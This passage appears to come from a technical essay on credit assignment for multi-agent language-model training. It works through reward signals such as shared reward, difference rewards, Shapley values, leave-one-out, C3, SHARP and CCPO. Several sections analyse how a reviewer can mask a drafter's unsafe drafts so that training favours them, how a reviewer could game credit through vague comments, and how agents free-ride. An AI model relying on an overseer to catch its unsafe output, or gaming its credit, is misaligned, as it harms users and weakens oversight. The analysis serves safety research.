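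| Who is correct | Shared reward, on average | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward displaced from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Agent 1's contribution is the system's average reward minus what the system would receive if agent 1 were absent and the router always deployed agent 2. If both agents are correct, the system receives 1 either way, so agent 1 contributes nothing, but winner-take-all still gives it 0.8. If only agent 2 is correct, agent 1's presence lowers the system's average reward by 0.8, but winner-take-all gives agent 1 a reward of 0, the same as if it had done no harm. In every row, agent 1's winner-take-all reward equals its contribution plus the reward that agent 2 lost because the router picked agent 1.

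Ben-Gal and Tong's Theorem 1 is the same identity for gradients. Let *U*ᵢ be agent *i*'s private utility, the average reward that winner-take-all pays it. In each episode exactly one agent collects the reward, so the private utilities add up to *J*. The theorem assumes that agent *i*'s weights affect the router only through the answers it writes. Then the average winner-take-all update is ∇*U*ᵢ, and it differs from the gradient of the system's expected reward by

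∇*U*ᵢ − ∇*J* = −∇ Σ *U*ⱼ, with the sum over all other agents *j*

where all gradients refer to agent *i*'s weights. The update therefore includes a push to lower what the other agents earn. The bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers, because then nothing that agent *i* writes can take a selection away from the others.

This kind of bias can favour unsafe behaviour. Suppose agent 2 always gives a safe, correct answer, which scores 1. If agent 1 does the same, the router picks each agent half the time. If agent 1 instead gives bolder answers, the router picks them 90% of the time, but one in five is harmful and scores 0. Under winner-take-all, agent 1 earns an average of 0.5 with safe answers and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with bold ones, so training favours the bold answers. But the system's expected reward falls from 1 to 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.82. A shared reward would favour the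 safe answers, because agent 1's own reward would also fall from 1 to 0.82.

The proof is solid, but the evidence from training is weaker. Ben-Gal and Tong simulated eight small systems in which they could calculate every expected reward exactly. Winner-take-all ended below shared reward in all eight, achieving on average 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 99% for shared reward. In their measurements on language models, the bias was too small to detect statistically. The nine-agent test can't show the effect of the bias, because its router picks at random, which makes winner-take-all unbiased. Winner-take-all is also less noisy than shared reward, because an agent gets nothing when the router picks another agent, so chance variation in the other agent's results doesn't affect its reward. In the nine-agent test, at a learning rate of 0.00001, winner-take-all gained 6.5 points,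 more than either of the other signals.

### Blindness: a correct update for an incomplete score

Now suppose the drafter gets a gradient-correct signal with all the noise removed. It writes an unsafe draft with probability *u*. As before, the reviewer catches unsafe passages with probability *q*, an unsafe draft raises the task score by *g*, a safe draft scores 1, and an unsafe draft scores *q* + *g* on average. The system's expected reward is

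*J* = 1 − *u*(1 − *q* − *g*)

If a single weight sets the log-odds of an unsafe draft, the average update to that weight is proportional to

*u*(1 − *u*)(*q* + *g* − 1)

With a perfect reviewer and no task gain, *q* is 1 and *g* is 0, so the update is zero whatever *u* is. A drafter that starts out writing unsafe drafts 30% of the time will still do so after a million episodes of training, unless training on other prompts changes it. The zero update is correct for this reward, because the system's expected reward doesn't depend on what the drafter does.

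If the reviewer is good but not perfect, and *g* is still zero, the update does discourage unsafe drafts, in proportion to 1 − *q*. The training signal with a reviewer that catches 99% of unsafe passages is a tenth as strong as with one that catches 90%, so the drafter needs about ten times as many episodes to improve by the same amount.

A task gain *g* can make unsafe drafts score more than safe ones, which happens when *q* + *g* > 1. The table shows which behaviour earns the most when *g* = 0.1.

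| Reviewer's catch rate | Average score of an unsafe draft | Drafting that earns most | Harmful outputs if the drafter adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.90 | safe | 0% |
| 89% | 0.99 | safe | 0% |
| 91% | 1.01 | unsafe | 9% |
| 95% | 1.05 | unsafe | 5% |
| 99% | 1.09 | unsafe | 1% |

With an 80% reviewer, unsafe drafts lose more reward than they gain, so training keeps the drafter safe and no harmful outputs reach the user. With a 95% reviewer, the drafter's best policy is to always write unsafe drafts, and 5% of the outputs are harmful. Replacing the weaker reviewer with the stronger one would make the system more harmful once the drafter had adapted. The worst case is a reviewer just above the threshold, where the share of harmful outputs is almost as large as *g*. Beyond that point, a better reviewer reduces harm, but only a perfect one brings it back to zero.

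This may be the right trade. The score deducts 1 point for a harmful output, so at *q* = 0.95 the drafter accepts an expected loss of 0.05 for a gain of 0.1. If 1 point accurately reflects the harm, people are better off with the fuller answers and the occasional failure. But the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is *h* points, unsafe drafting raises the expected score only if *g* > (1 − *q*)*h*. With *h* = 10, the expected loss at *q* = 0.95 is 0.5, five times the gain, and the reviewer would have to catch more than 99% of harmful outputs for unsafe drafting to raise the expected score.

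Even if the score penalizes harmful outputs by the right amount, it includes no penalty for an unsafe draft that the reviewer catches. If such a draft still does harm, for instance by passing a patient's record to another agent, the score for unsafe drafting is too high by exactly the amount of that harm. A penalty on the draft itself could correct this.

### When the reviewer learns too

The table treats the reviewer's catch rate as fixed, but a shared reward trains both agents. The training pressure on the reviewer to improve is proportional to *u*, because the reviewer can increase its reward only by catching more of the unsafe drafts it receives. In one of two possible end states, the drafter becomes safe, the reviewer stops improving, and the system scores 1. In the other, the drafter writes only unsafe drafts, the reviewer catches them all, and the system scores 1 + *g*.

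The second state has the higher score, and average updates can lead there even if they favour safety at first. Suppose that *g* is 0.1, the drafter starts with 30% unsafe drafts, the reviewer starts with a catch rate of 80%, and each agent has a single weight that sets the log-odds of its rate. If both learn at the same rate, the drafter becomes somewhat safer at first, but it is still unsafe about 26% of the time when the reviewer reaches 90%. After that, each improvement in the reviewer strengthens the push towards unsafe drafts. If the limits of a small model, for example, kept the reviewer below 90%, the drafter would continue to become safer. Real models have far more than one weight each, so the numbers are only an illustration, but the example shows that a developer can't predict the drafter's behaviour from the reviewer's catch rate at the start of training.

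### Free-riding

A shared score can also hide an agent that does nothing. In Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams*, people put in less effort because each gets only a share of the result. Suppose a worker's effort is a burden equal to 1 unit of earnings and adds 3 units to the team's earnings, which the team divides equally. In a team of two, the worker receives 1.5 units for the effort, which is more than the burden. In a team of four, the worker receives only 0.75, so each of the four is better off making no effort, even though each one who does so reduces the team's earnings by 3.

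Language models that each receive the whole score don't have this problem, but they can free-ride for other reasons. The score may include a penalty for effort, as it did for queries in Malenfant's game. Or another agent may do the work anyway, so an extra contribution doesn't raise the score and training doesn't encourage it. For example, if a perfect reviewer checks the draft, the drafter's care over safety adds nothing to the result.

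In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found another cause in the training rule. They studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns at a mathematics problem. Both agents are the same model with different instructions, and every turn gets the same signal, based on the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or repeated what the planning agent had written. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent had much less afterwards.

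The researchers trace the problem to dividing by the number of turns. Suppose two runs from the same point both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. ReMA's training rule weights each turn of the short run by a half and each turn of the long run by a quarter, so the actions that led to the short run become more likely. Early in training, runs with blank or copied outputs tended to be shorter, so the rule reinforced them. The researchers also say that a short run gets a milder penalty when both runs fail. That doesn't follow from their theorem, which implies that the shorter run gets the larger adjustment, whether it is a reward or a penalty.

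This is bias in the sense used above, because the updates favour short runs even if longer ones are equally good for the system. Removing the division reduced the free-riding but didn't eliminate it, so the division can't be the only cause. Although one of the two agents had nearly stopped working, accuracy on MATH500 fell only from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems out of 500. An instruction not to give trivial responses brought accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent's influence stayed below its level before training.

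### Training only the coordinator

A developer can also avoid giving an agent misleading feedback by not training it. Moonshot did this with the subagents in its "agent swarm", where an orchestrator model splits a task into parts for them to work on in parallel. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their outputs as observations, much like search results.

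The report gives two reasons for freezing the subagents, unstable training and ambiguous credit. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that every subagent worked flawlessly (the masked error), and a failure doesn't mean that all of them made mistakes (the unfair penalty). The report treats these as problems for performance rather than safety. It doesn't compare this setup with one that trains the subagents too, so it doesn't show how much freezing helps.

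The orchestrator still needed extra rewards, because if it were scored only on the overall result, it could settle into doing all the work itself, which the report calls "serial collapse". Moonshot therefore added a reward for creating subagents. But the orchestrator could earn that reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so Moonshot also rewarded subtasks that the subagents finish. Both extra rewards shrink to zero during training, leaving only the score for the overall result.

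It is hard to know how common this arrangement is. In the survey of orchestration, Zhang calls Moonshot's system the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe agents that work in parallel but don't disclose whether the companies use reinforcement learning to train their coordination.

Freezing a subagent prevents both harmful and useful learning. A frozen drafter that writes unsafe drafts 30% of the time on a given set of instructions will keep doing so. But the orchestrator chooses those instructions, and it is still learning from the final result. If a certain wording makes the drafter write fuller but unsafe drafts, and the reviewer catches enough of them that *g* exceeds 1 − *q*, that wording earns the orchestrator more reward. The share of unsafe drafts can then rise even though the drafter's weights don't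 change.

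## Crediting each agent with what it changed

An agent's feedback contains less noise from its teammates if it covers only the part of the group's result that the agent changed. To find that part, a developer compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had been absent or had written something else. Researchers call this *counterfactual credit*. It can make training faster and steadier, but most versions give a drafter the same credit for a safe draft as for an unsafe one that the reviewer fixed.

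### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer further developed their two requirements for an agent's private utility in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). A private utility is *factored* if every change in the agent's own action moves the private utility and the world utility (the score of the whole system) in the same direction. Its *learnability* is how strongly it responds to the agent's own action compared with the other agents' actions. A shared reward is factored because the two utilities are identical, but in a large team its learnability is low.

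A *difference reward* keeps the agreement and improves the learnability. It has the form

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ, *c*)

where *G* is the world utility, *z* is what all the agents did, *z*₋ᵢ is what everyone except agent *i* did, and *c* is a fixed replacement for agent *i*'s action. Wolpert and Tumer named this the *Wonderful Life Utility*, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. If *c* means doing nothing, *D*ᵢ is the agent's leave-one-out contribution.

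The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent *i* did, so *D*ᵢ and *G* change by the same amount when the agent changes its action. This makes the difference reward factored. The gain in learnability can be large. In the earlier game with 101 agents, each agent needed about 400 trials to estimate its own effect from the team's total. Its difference reward is exactly the 0 or 1 points that it added to the total, so it needs to try each action only once.

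The *Aristocrat Utility* subtracts an average instead of the result of one fixed replacement:

*A*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − Σₐ πᵢ(*a*) × *G*(*z*₋ᵢ, *a*)

where πᵢ(*a*) is the probability that agent *i* chooses action *a*. The agent gets a positive reward if it did better than it usually does, given what the others did.

Being factored is normally an advantage, but it means that these rewards can't reveal masking. With a perfect reviewer, switching from a safe draft to an unsafe one doesn't change *G*, so it doesn't change any difference reward either. For instance, the leave-one-out contribution is the score with the drafter minus the score without it. The score with the drafter is 1. Without the drafter, nothing reaches the user, which also scores 1 on a pure safety measure. The drafter therefore gets 1 − 1 = 0 whether its draft is safe or dangerous. A dangerous draft got 1 under a shared reward, but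 lowering that to 0 doesn't help, because training responds only to the difference between the rewards for safe and dangerous drafts.

### Removing an agent and redrawing its output

Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways to measure what an agent contributed. *Removal* deletes the agent and runs the smaller system. *Retention* keeps the agent in place but averages over the outputs it would usually produce. The Wonderful Life Utility with a null action is a form of removal, and the Aristocrat Utility is a form of retention.

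The two measures can give quite different numbers for the same answer, because removal measures whether the system needed the agent, while redrawing measures whether the agent did better than usual. In the earlier example of a router that picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time, agent 1's contribution by removal was 0 when both answers were correct. Suppose agent 1 gets this kind of problem right only 60% of the time. Its contribution by redrawing is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, the amount by which redrawing its correct answer would lower the system's average reward.

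For training, the choice between removal and redrawing matters less than it might appear from these numbers. Suppose the drafter is unsafe 30% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of unsafe passages. An unsafe draft scores 0.9 on average and a safe one scores 1. With removal, the unsafe draft gets −0.1 and the safe one gets 0. Redrawing compares each draft with the drafter's overall average of 0.97, so they get −0.07 and +0.03. The gap between safe and unsafe drafts is 0.1 with either method, the same as under a shared reward. With a perfect reviewer, the gap is zero in all three cases.

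Some systems stop working when an agent is missing, so removal is not always practical. Redrawing the agent's output is possible in any system, but it requires some way to find out what would have happened if the agent had produced a different output.

### From COMA to reruns

In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues used a prediction to address that difficulty. Their method, COMA, trained teams of units in the computer game StarCraft. A neural network called a critic learned to predict the team's future reward from the state of the game and the actions of all the units. For each unit, COMA took the prediction for the action the unit chose and subtracted the average prediction for all the actions the unit could have chosen, holding the other units' actions fixed. This is the Aristocrat Utility with a learned estimate in place of the true *G*.

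COMA relies on a short list of possible actions. A language model's action is a whole message, and nobody can list every possible message. But a conversation has an advantage over a battle, because a program can return to an earlier point in the text and continue differently. Chen and colleagues use this in a method they call C3. They go back to the point just before a message, have the agent write several alternatives, and let the rest of the team finish the run several times from each one. The credit for alternative *j* is

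*Â*ⱼ = *Q̂*ⱼ − (average of *Q̂* over the other alternatives)

where *Q̂*ⱼ is the average final score of the runs that continue from it. (If the alternatives have different numbers of runs, the average weights them accordingly.)

The result is unbiased if the record of the run contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool outputs, stored memory and the choice of which agent speaks. Anything random can be drawn again, but this adds noise. If an agent has changed the outside world, for example by sending an email, restoring the text does not undo the change, so the result may be biased.

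Using four continuations per alternative, C3 ranked the alternatives in a two-agent mathematics team, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate reference based on 16 continuations. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest correlation it could be expected to reach. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29. Chen and colleagues also used C3 to train the team. In tests that limited answers to 512 tokens, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 82.8% over five training runs, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives both agents a shared score and 69.3% for one with a learned critic. On GSM8K, under the same limit, C3 and the shared score tied at 93.4%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and only one training run per method, C3 improved on the untrained model by an average of 2.26 points over four benchmarks, compared with 1.17 for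 the critic.

The measurements on longer teams are more relevant to masking. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent chain, 0.15 with five agents and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the alternatives differed less in value, though noise also grew somewhat. The variance of their true values dropped from 0.077 with two agents to 0.003 with ten, where the first message hardly affected the result. A perfect reviewer likewise removes the difference in score between safe and unsafe drafts, because every continuation ends with a score of 1. C3 would then correctly show that the choice of draft did not affect the score.

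### Why one number per agent is not enough

Ben-Gal and Tong asked whether they could assign each agent one fixed number so that any group's value would equal the sum of its members' numbers. They measured value relative to the empty group, which therefore has a value of 0.

The drafter and reviewer example shows why one number per agent is not enough. A drafter that has written an unsafe draft has a value of −1 alone, because the draft goes out and lowers the safety score from 1 to 0. The reviewer alone has a value of 0. These values add up to −1, but the pair's value is 0 because it produces a safe answer. The difference of 1 comes from the reviewer's deletion, which has value only when there is something to delete.

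Their Proposition 2 proves the general result. One number per agent can account for every group's value only if the agents don't interact, meaning that an agent changes the value by the same amount whichever other agents are present. If agents do interact, an agent needs a separate contribution for each group that it might join:

Δᵢ|ₛ = *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)

where *v*(*S*) is the value of group *S* before agent *i* joins it. Proposition 3 shows that this is the only definition under which the contributions add up to the group's value for every order in which its members could join. The drafter's contribution is −1 if the reviewer is absent and 0 if the reviewer is already there.

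An agent's contribution depends on which other agents are already present, so a team of *n* agents has *n* × 2^(*n*−1) possible contributions, or 5,120 for a team of ten. Training requires a single score for each agent's output, which means choosing one contribution or combining several. The leave-one-out contribution is the one measured when all the other agents are already present. If one of them is a perfect reviewer, an unsafe draft does no damage.

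### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed an average in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). Imagine that the agents join the group one at a time in random order. An agent's *Shapley value* is the average change in the group's score at the moment when it joins:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't contain agent *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the agents in which exactly the members of *S* come before agent *i*. Agents that contribute equally to every group get equal values, an agent that never changes the score gets 0, and the values of all agents add up to *v*(everyone) − *v*(nobody).

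An unsafe drafter and a perfect reviewer can join in only two orders. If the drafter joins first, the safety score falls from 1 to 0. If the reviewer joins first, the score stays at 1 when the drafter joins. The drafter's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, (−1 + 0)/2 = −½. The reviewer gets +½, because it raises the score from 0 to 1 when it joins second and changes nothing when it joins first. If the draft is safe, both agents get 0, so the Shapley value distinguishes a safe draft from an unsafe one that the reviewer repaired.

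Redundant reviewers weaken the signal. If each of *k* reviewers would catch the passage alone, the drafter lowers the score only when it joins before all of them, which happens in 1/(*k* + 1) of the possible orders. Its value is therefore −1/(*k* + 1), or −0.1 with nine reviewers. Each reviewer's value is 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), or ⅙ with two reviewers. The leave-one-out contributions of those two reviewers would both be 0, because removing either one wouldn't change the result.

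Leave-one-out credit can also fail to show who is responsible for a harmful result. Suppose two agents each do something unsafe, and either act alone would cause the harm. If a developer removes one agent, the other still causes the harm, so both get 0. The Shapley value averages each agent's contribution over both orders in which they could join. The first to join gets −1 and the second gets 0, so each agent averages −½.

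| Situation | System output | Leave-one-out, each unsafe agent | Shapley value, each unsafe agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe draft, no reviewer | harmful | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe draft, one perfect reviewer | safe | 0 | −½ |
| Unsafe draft, *k* perfect reviewers | safe | 0 | −1/(*k* + 1) |
| One unsafe vote among nine | safe | 0 | −1/9 |
| Two unsafe agents, either alone causes harm | harmful | 0 | −½ |

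(For the vote, a tie counts as safe.)

In training, the two unsafe agents' credit may not stay at zero, because sometimes one of them behaves safely and the other then gets −1. But if each agent is unsafe 99% of the time, an unsafe agent's partner is safe in only one episode in 100, so an unsafe act gets an average leave-one-out credit of −0.01. With a shared reward, the average gap between safe and unsafe acts is also 0.01. With the Shapley value, an unsafe act gets about −0.5 on average.

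The Shapley value also raises the task gain *g* above which an unsafe draft earns more than a safe one. Under a shared reward, this threshold is 1 − *q*, where *q* is the reviewer's catch rate. An unsafe draft scores *g* − 1 more than a safe one without a reviewer and *q* + *g* − 1 more with one. The Shapley value averages these differences, which gives *g* − (1 − *q*/2) and a threshold of 1 − *q*/2. With a 95% reviewer, the threshold is 0.525, compared with 0.05 under a shared reward. The Shapley threshold falls as reviewers are added. With *k* perfect reviewers, it is 1/(*k* + 1), so a gain of 0.1 is enough to favour unsafe drafts once there are ten reviewers.

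The drawback of this protection is that the Shapley value trains the drafter partly for smaller systems that the developer doesn't intend to deploy. Ben-Gal and Tong show that when absent agents are removed, only the leave-one-out contribution is guaranteed to be gradient-correct. The Shapley value also includes contributions measured in the smaller systems. With a perfect reviewer and a gain of 0.1, it pushes the drafter towards safe drafts that score 0.1 less in the real system. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether an unsafe draft does any harm when the reviewer catches it.

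We can also calculate a Shapley value by redrawing the absent agents' outputs instead of removing the agents. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this version is gradient-correct. But a group without the reviewer then has a redrawn reviewer in it, and a perfect reviewer catches the passage on every draw, so the drafter gets 0 again. Any gradient-correct signal has this limitation, because its average update is the same as the shared reward's.

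Both removal-based methods can also reward a reviewer for its partner's mistakes. The reviewer's leave-one-out contribution is 1 if the draft was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. This is harmless when the reviewer sees the draft only once, because the reviewer can't influence what the drafter wrote. But if the reviewer comments over several rounds, it can earn more credit in the last round by making vague comments that leave the next draft unsafe. The subtracted score then depends on the reviewer's own earlier output, so it no longer meets the condition for an unbiased baseline.

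### Versions for language models

Despite its name, the best-known Shapley method for language-model teams doesn't calculate Shapley values. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, short for Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy. A planner splits a question into subtasks, and workers use tools such as web search to carry them out. Each agent's reward combines the accuracy of the final answer, a marginal credit, and a score for valid tool calls. The paper gives the full Shapley formula but calls it too expensive, and uses this for the credit of worker *m*:

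credit = (accuracy of the run) − (accuracy with worker *m* masked out)

Each worker's credit is its leave-one-out contribution, so a worker whose mistake another agent corrects gets the same credit as a worker who made no difference. The planner gets a multiple of the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. A harmful worker therefore lowers this part of the planner's reward no more than an idle worker would.

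With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the strongest competing system, which gives all agents a shared reward. The gains ranged from 0.19 points on FRAMES to 3.76 on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, the score was 47.00 without marginal credit, 47.60 when only the planner received it, 48.00 when only the workers did, and 50.76 when both did. MATPO also scored 47.00, so it is unclear whether the comparison with that figure separates the effect of marginal credit from that of SHARP's extra reward for tool calls.

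The paper also counts how many worker calls helped or hurt. With SHARP, 12.96% had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit, compared with 11.03% and 5.48% before. The other 83% or so had zero credit because they didn't affect whether the answer was correct. Some of those workers may have done nothing useful, repeated what others had found, or made errors that the planner ignored.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses leave-one-out credit explicitly. In its CCPO method, a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver uses it to produce the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's credit is a mixture of the team score and its solo score.

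CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models in its main comparison, by between 1.0 and 2.2 points. Across all benchmarks in that comparison, it was ahead in 13 of 18 cases. But on the AMC23 competition problems, it scored 15 points higher than the shared reward with one model and 12.5 points lower with another. An OLMo model trained with a different algorithm reached 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with a shared reward. These are all single runs, and CCPO used extra computation to score the Solver alone, so the evidence for a general improvement is modest. The paper acknowledges both limitations, and also that leave-one-out credit can be misleading when agents interact strongly.

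Zhang's survey of credit assignment lists both CCPO and C3 as leave-one-out methods. CCPO leaves an agent out of the system, while C3 leaves a message out of the average that serves as that message's baseline. Chen and colleagues argue that deleting an agent gives later agents an input they would not otherwise receive, which shifts the credit estimate by an amount that more runs can't remove. The shift is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank, but it can mislead a developer who compares credit between agents.

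A proposal from Argonne National Laboratory does use the full Shapley value. In it, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, describe how to turn one system score into a reward for every message. They report no experiments. For a successful run, they first calculate each agent's Shapley value φᵢ and then divide it among the agent's messages. A judge labels each message +1 if it pushed in the direction of the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it pushed against it, and 0 if it did neither. The reward for message *t* is

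*r* = φᵢ × [1/*k*ᵢ + λ(*s*ₜ − *s̄*)]

where *k*ᵢ is the number of messages the agent wrote, *s*ₜ is the label, *s̄* is the agent's average label, and λ is a constant of at most ½. Suppose that the drafter has a Shapley value of −½ and wrote two messages, one with the dangerous passage (+1) and one that tried to withdraw it (−1). With λ = ¼, the dangerous message gets −0.375 and the attempted repair gets −0.125. The total is always φᵢ, so an agent with no credit gets nothing for any of its messages, whatever the judge thinks of them.

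Yang and colleagues state that the agents' credits add up to the system's score. This is true only if the empty group scores 0. That assumption makes sense for a task such as a database query, where a system that does nothing fails. But a system that does nothing is safe, so it scores 1 on a safety score. The credits for a masked draft are −½ and +½, which add up to 0, although the system scored 1. The framework also defines each agent's share as its credit divided by the total, which here would mean dividing by zero. If the empty group's score is subtracted from the system's score, as Ben-Gal and Tong do, the credits add up to the result.

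The same assumption affects what happens after a failure. When the system scores 0, the Shapley values would have to add up to zero, so Yang and colleagues look for the first harmful message instead. On a safety score, the credits after a harmful result add up to −1, and the two unsafe agents in the table would split the blame equally. Yang and colleagues therefore drop the Shapley value in a case where it works well.

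They also claim that an agent gets almost no credit for duplicating another agent's work. This holds for an agent that can only copy. But if two agents could each solve the task alone, the Shapley value gives each ½, because each has an even chance of joining first. The leave-one-out contribution gives both 0.

### What replaces an absent agent

All of these results depend on what the system does when an agent is missing. The drafter's Shapley value is −½ if the draft goes straight to the user when there is no reviewer. If the software instead holds every draft until a reviewer approves it, the user receives nothing when the reviewer is missing, which is safe. The unsafe draft then never lowers the score, and the drafter's Shapley value is 0.

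Yang and colleagues allow several replacements, such as an agent that returns an empty result, a weaker model of the same type, or a frozen reference model. They warn that too weak a replacement overstates a specialist's value, while one that is too strong can hide a real contribution. For masking, the two roles must be considered separately.

Comparing the group's score with what it would get using a frozen copy of the drafter, rather than no drafter, changes the drafter's rewards but not the gap between safe and unsafe drafts. Suppose the group scores 1 with a safe draft and 0.5 on average with an unsafe one. If the copy is unsafe 30% of the time, the baseline falls from 1 to 0.85. A safe draft then gets +0.15 and an unsafe one gets −0.35, so the gap is still 0.5.

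The reviewer's replacement matters much more. If a reviewer with catch rate *q*′ replaces a perfect one, the drafter's value for an unsafe draft is −(1 − *q*′)/2. This is −0.5 with no reviewer, −0.2 with one that catches 60% of unsafe passages, and 0 with a frozen copy of the perfect reviewer. A developer who chose realistic replacements for every role, perhaps to be fair, would hide the unsafe draft again.

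The number of reruns is another constraint. Leave-one-out credit needs one rerun per agent. An exact Shapley value needs a score for each of the 2^*n* possible groups, which is 1,024 for ten agents and about a million for twenty. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling random orders instead and say that a few hundred are enough to rank the agents reliably, though they don't test this. With 200 orders, twenty agents need about 4,000 runs, and ten agents need up to 2,000, which is more than the exact calculation. Small samples can also miss a masked agent. An unsafe drafter with nine perfect reviewers lowers the score in only one order out of ten, so there is a 35% chance that ten random orders show no effect.

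Reruns that redraw one message can require fewer new messages because they reuse everything before it. In the two-agent team, C3 had the first agent write two alternatives and continued each one four times, which took ten messages per problem instead of the 16 needed for eight separate runs. Eight runs can be too few for a longer chain. Spread over five messages, they leave fewer than two alternatives for each, so there is nothing to compare.

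Ben-Gal and Tong avoid reruns by training a critic on ordinary records. The critic is given the outputs of a random subset of agents and learns to predict the reward. With enough data and a flexible enough critic, its predictions approach the values that redrawing the hidden agents' outputs would give. But if a system always uses a reviewer, its records don't include what happens without one, so they can't be used to calculate the score that would show the drafter is unsafe.

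In the running example, the missing score doesn't require a rerun. A drafter without a reviewer sends out its draft unchanged, so the score for that case is simply the score of the draft, which is the drafter's local reward. If *L* is the local reward and *G* is the global reward, both without a task gain, the drafter's Shapley value is

φ = ½(*L* − 1) + ½(*G* − 1)

For a masked draft, *L* is 0 and *G* is 1, which gives −½. The whole penalty comes from the local reward, which a developer can get by grading the draft before the reviewer edits it.

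## Scoring each response on its own

A local reward depends only on what an agent wrote. An unsafe draft loses a full point whatever the reviewer's catch rate *q*, even if there is no reviewer. Under a shared reward, the average penalty is 1 − *q*, so with a reviewer that catches 99% of unsafe passages and no task gain, the local penalty is 100 times as large.

In Bagnell and Ng's game, the global reward was the average of the local rewards, so the two could not diverge. A judge's scores for individual responses can diverge from the group's result, which may be bad even if every response scored well, or good even if the responses did not.

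### Who judges, and what the judge sees

Scoring a response with a fixed rule takes the least computation. Yang and colleagues suggest unit tests, database query validators, and data format checks for their framework at Argonne. A dangerous passage in ordinary prose rarely breaks such a rule, so judging it takes either a classifier, which is a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless, or a general language model with written instructions.

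In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) use two judges to train models that write out their reasoning before the final answer. The first, a classifier from IBM, reads the user's request and the whole reasoning, and returns a probability that the reasoning is safe. The second, a language model, checks the reasoning sentence by sentence for one that recognizes the harmful intent and acts on it by refusing, stopping or turning to something safer. Mentioning the harm and then carrying on doesn't count. The second judge agreed with human raters 95% of the time.

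A judge needs to see the request, because "yes, heat it slowly" may be cooking advice or part of a weapon recipe. The judge should not see the system output, because a judge who knows that the reviewer cleaned up the draft may go easy on it, and the score then depends on the reviewer again. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, faced a similar problem when they had a language model label the behaviour of agents in transcripts. The labelling model knew how each run had ended, so they told it not to reason backwards from the outcome. They also required it to quote the transcript for every behaviour it marked as present.

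### Steps and answers in a single model

Researchers have studied the same choice in single models. When a model solves a mathematics problem in several steps, a developer can score the final answer (outcome-based feedback) or the steps (process-based feedback). A wrong step that still leads to the right answer corresponds to a masked draft.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. In outcome-based training, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right answer. In process-based training, it learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the outcome-trained model and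 22.3% for the process-trained model. Human raters read 200 solutions with correct answers from each model and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-trained model's. For example, one solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right number of face masks.

The raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to see an error and 31.7% if one was enough. When a separate reward model picked the best of the 96 solutions, the rates fell to 12.4% and 4.4%, or to 3.5% for the imitating model if the reward model had learned from step labels. (The paper's abstract reports a drop from 14.0% to 3.4%, but the 14.0% belongs to an earlier model, PaLM, which had only seen a few examples in its prompt.)

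The reward model behind the 12.4% and 4.4% figures was trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right, but its ratings of individual steps matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In a team with a good reviewer, unsafe drafts usually lead to safe results, so a reward model trained on those results would be unlikely to learn to give the drafts low ratings.

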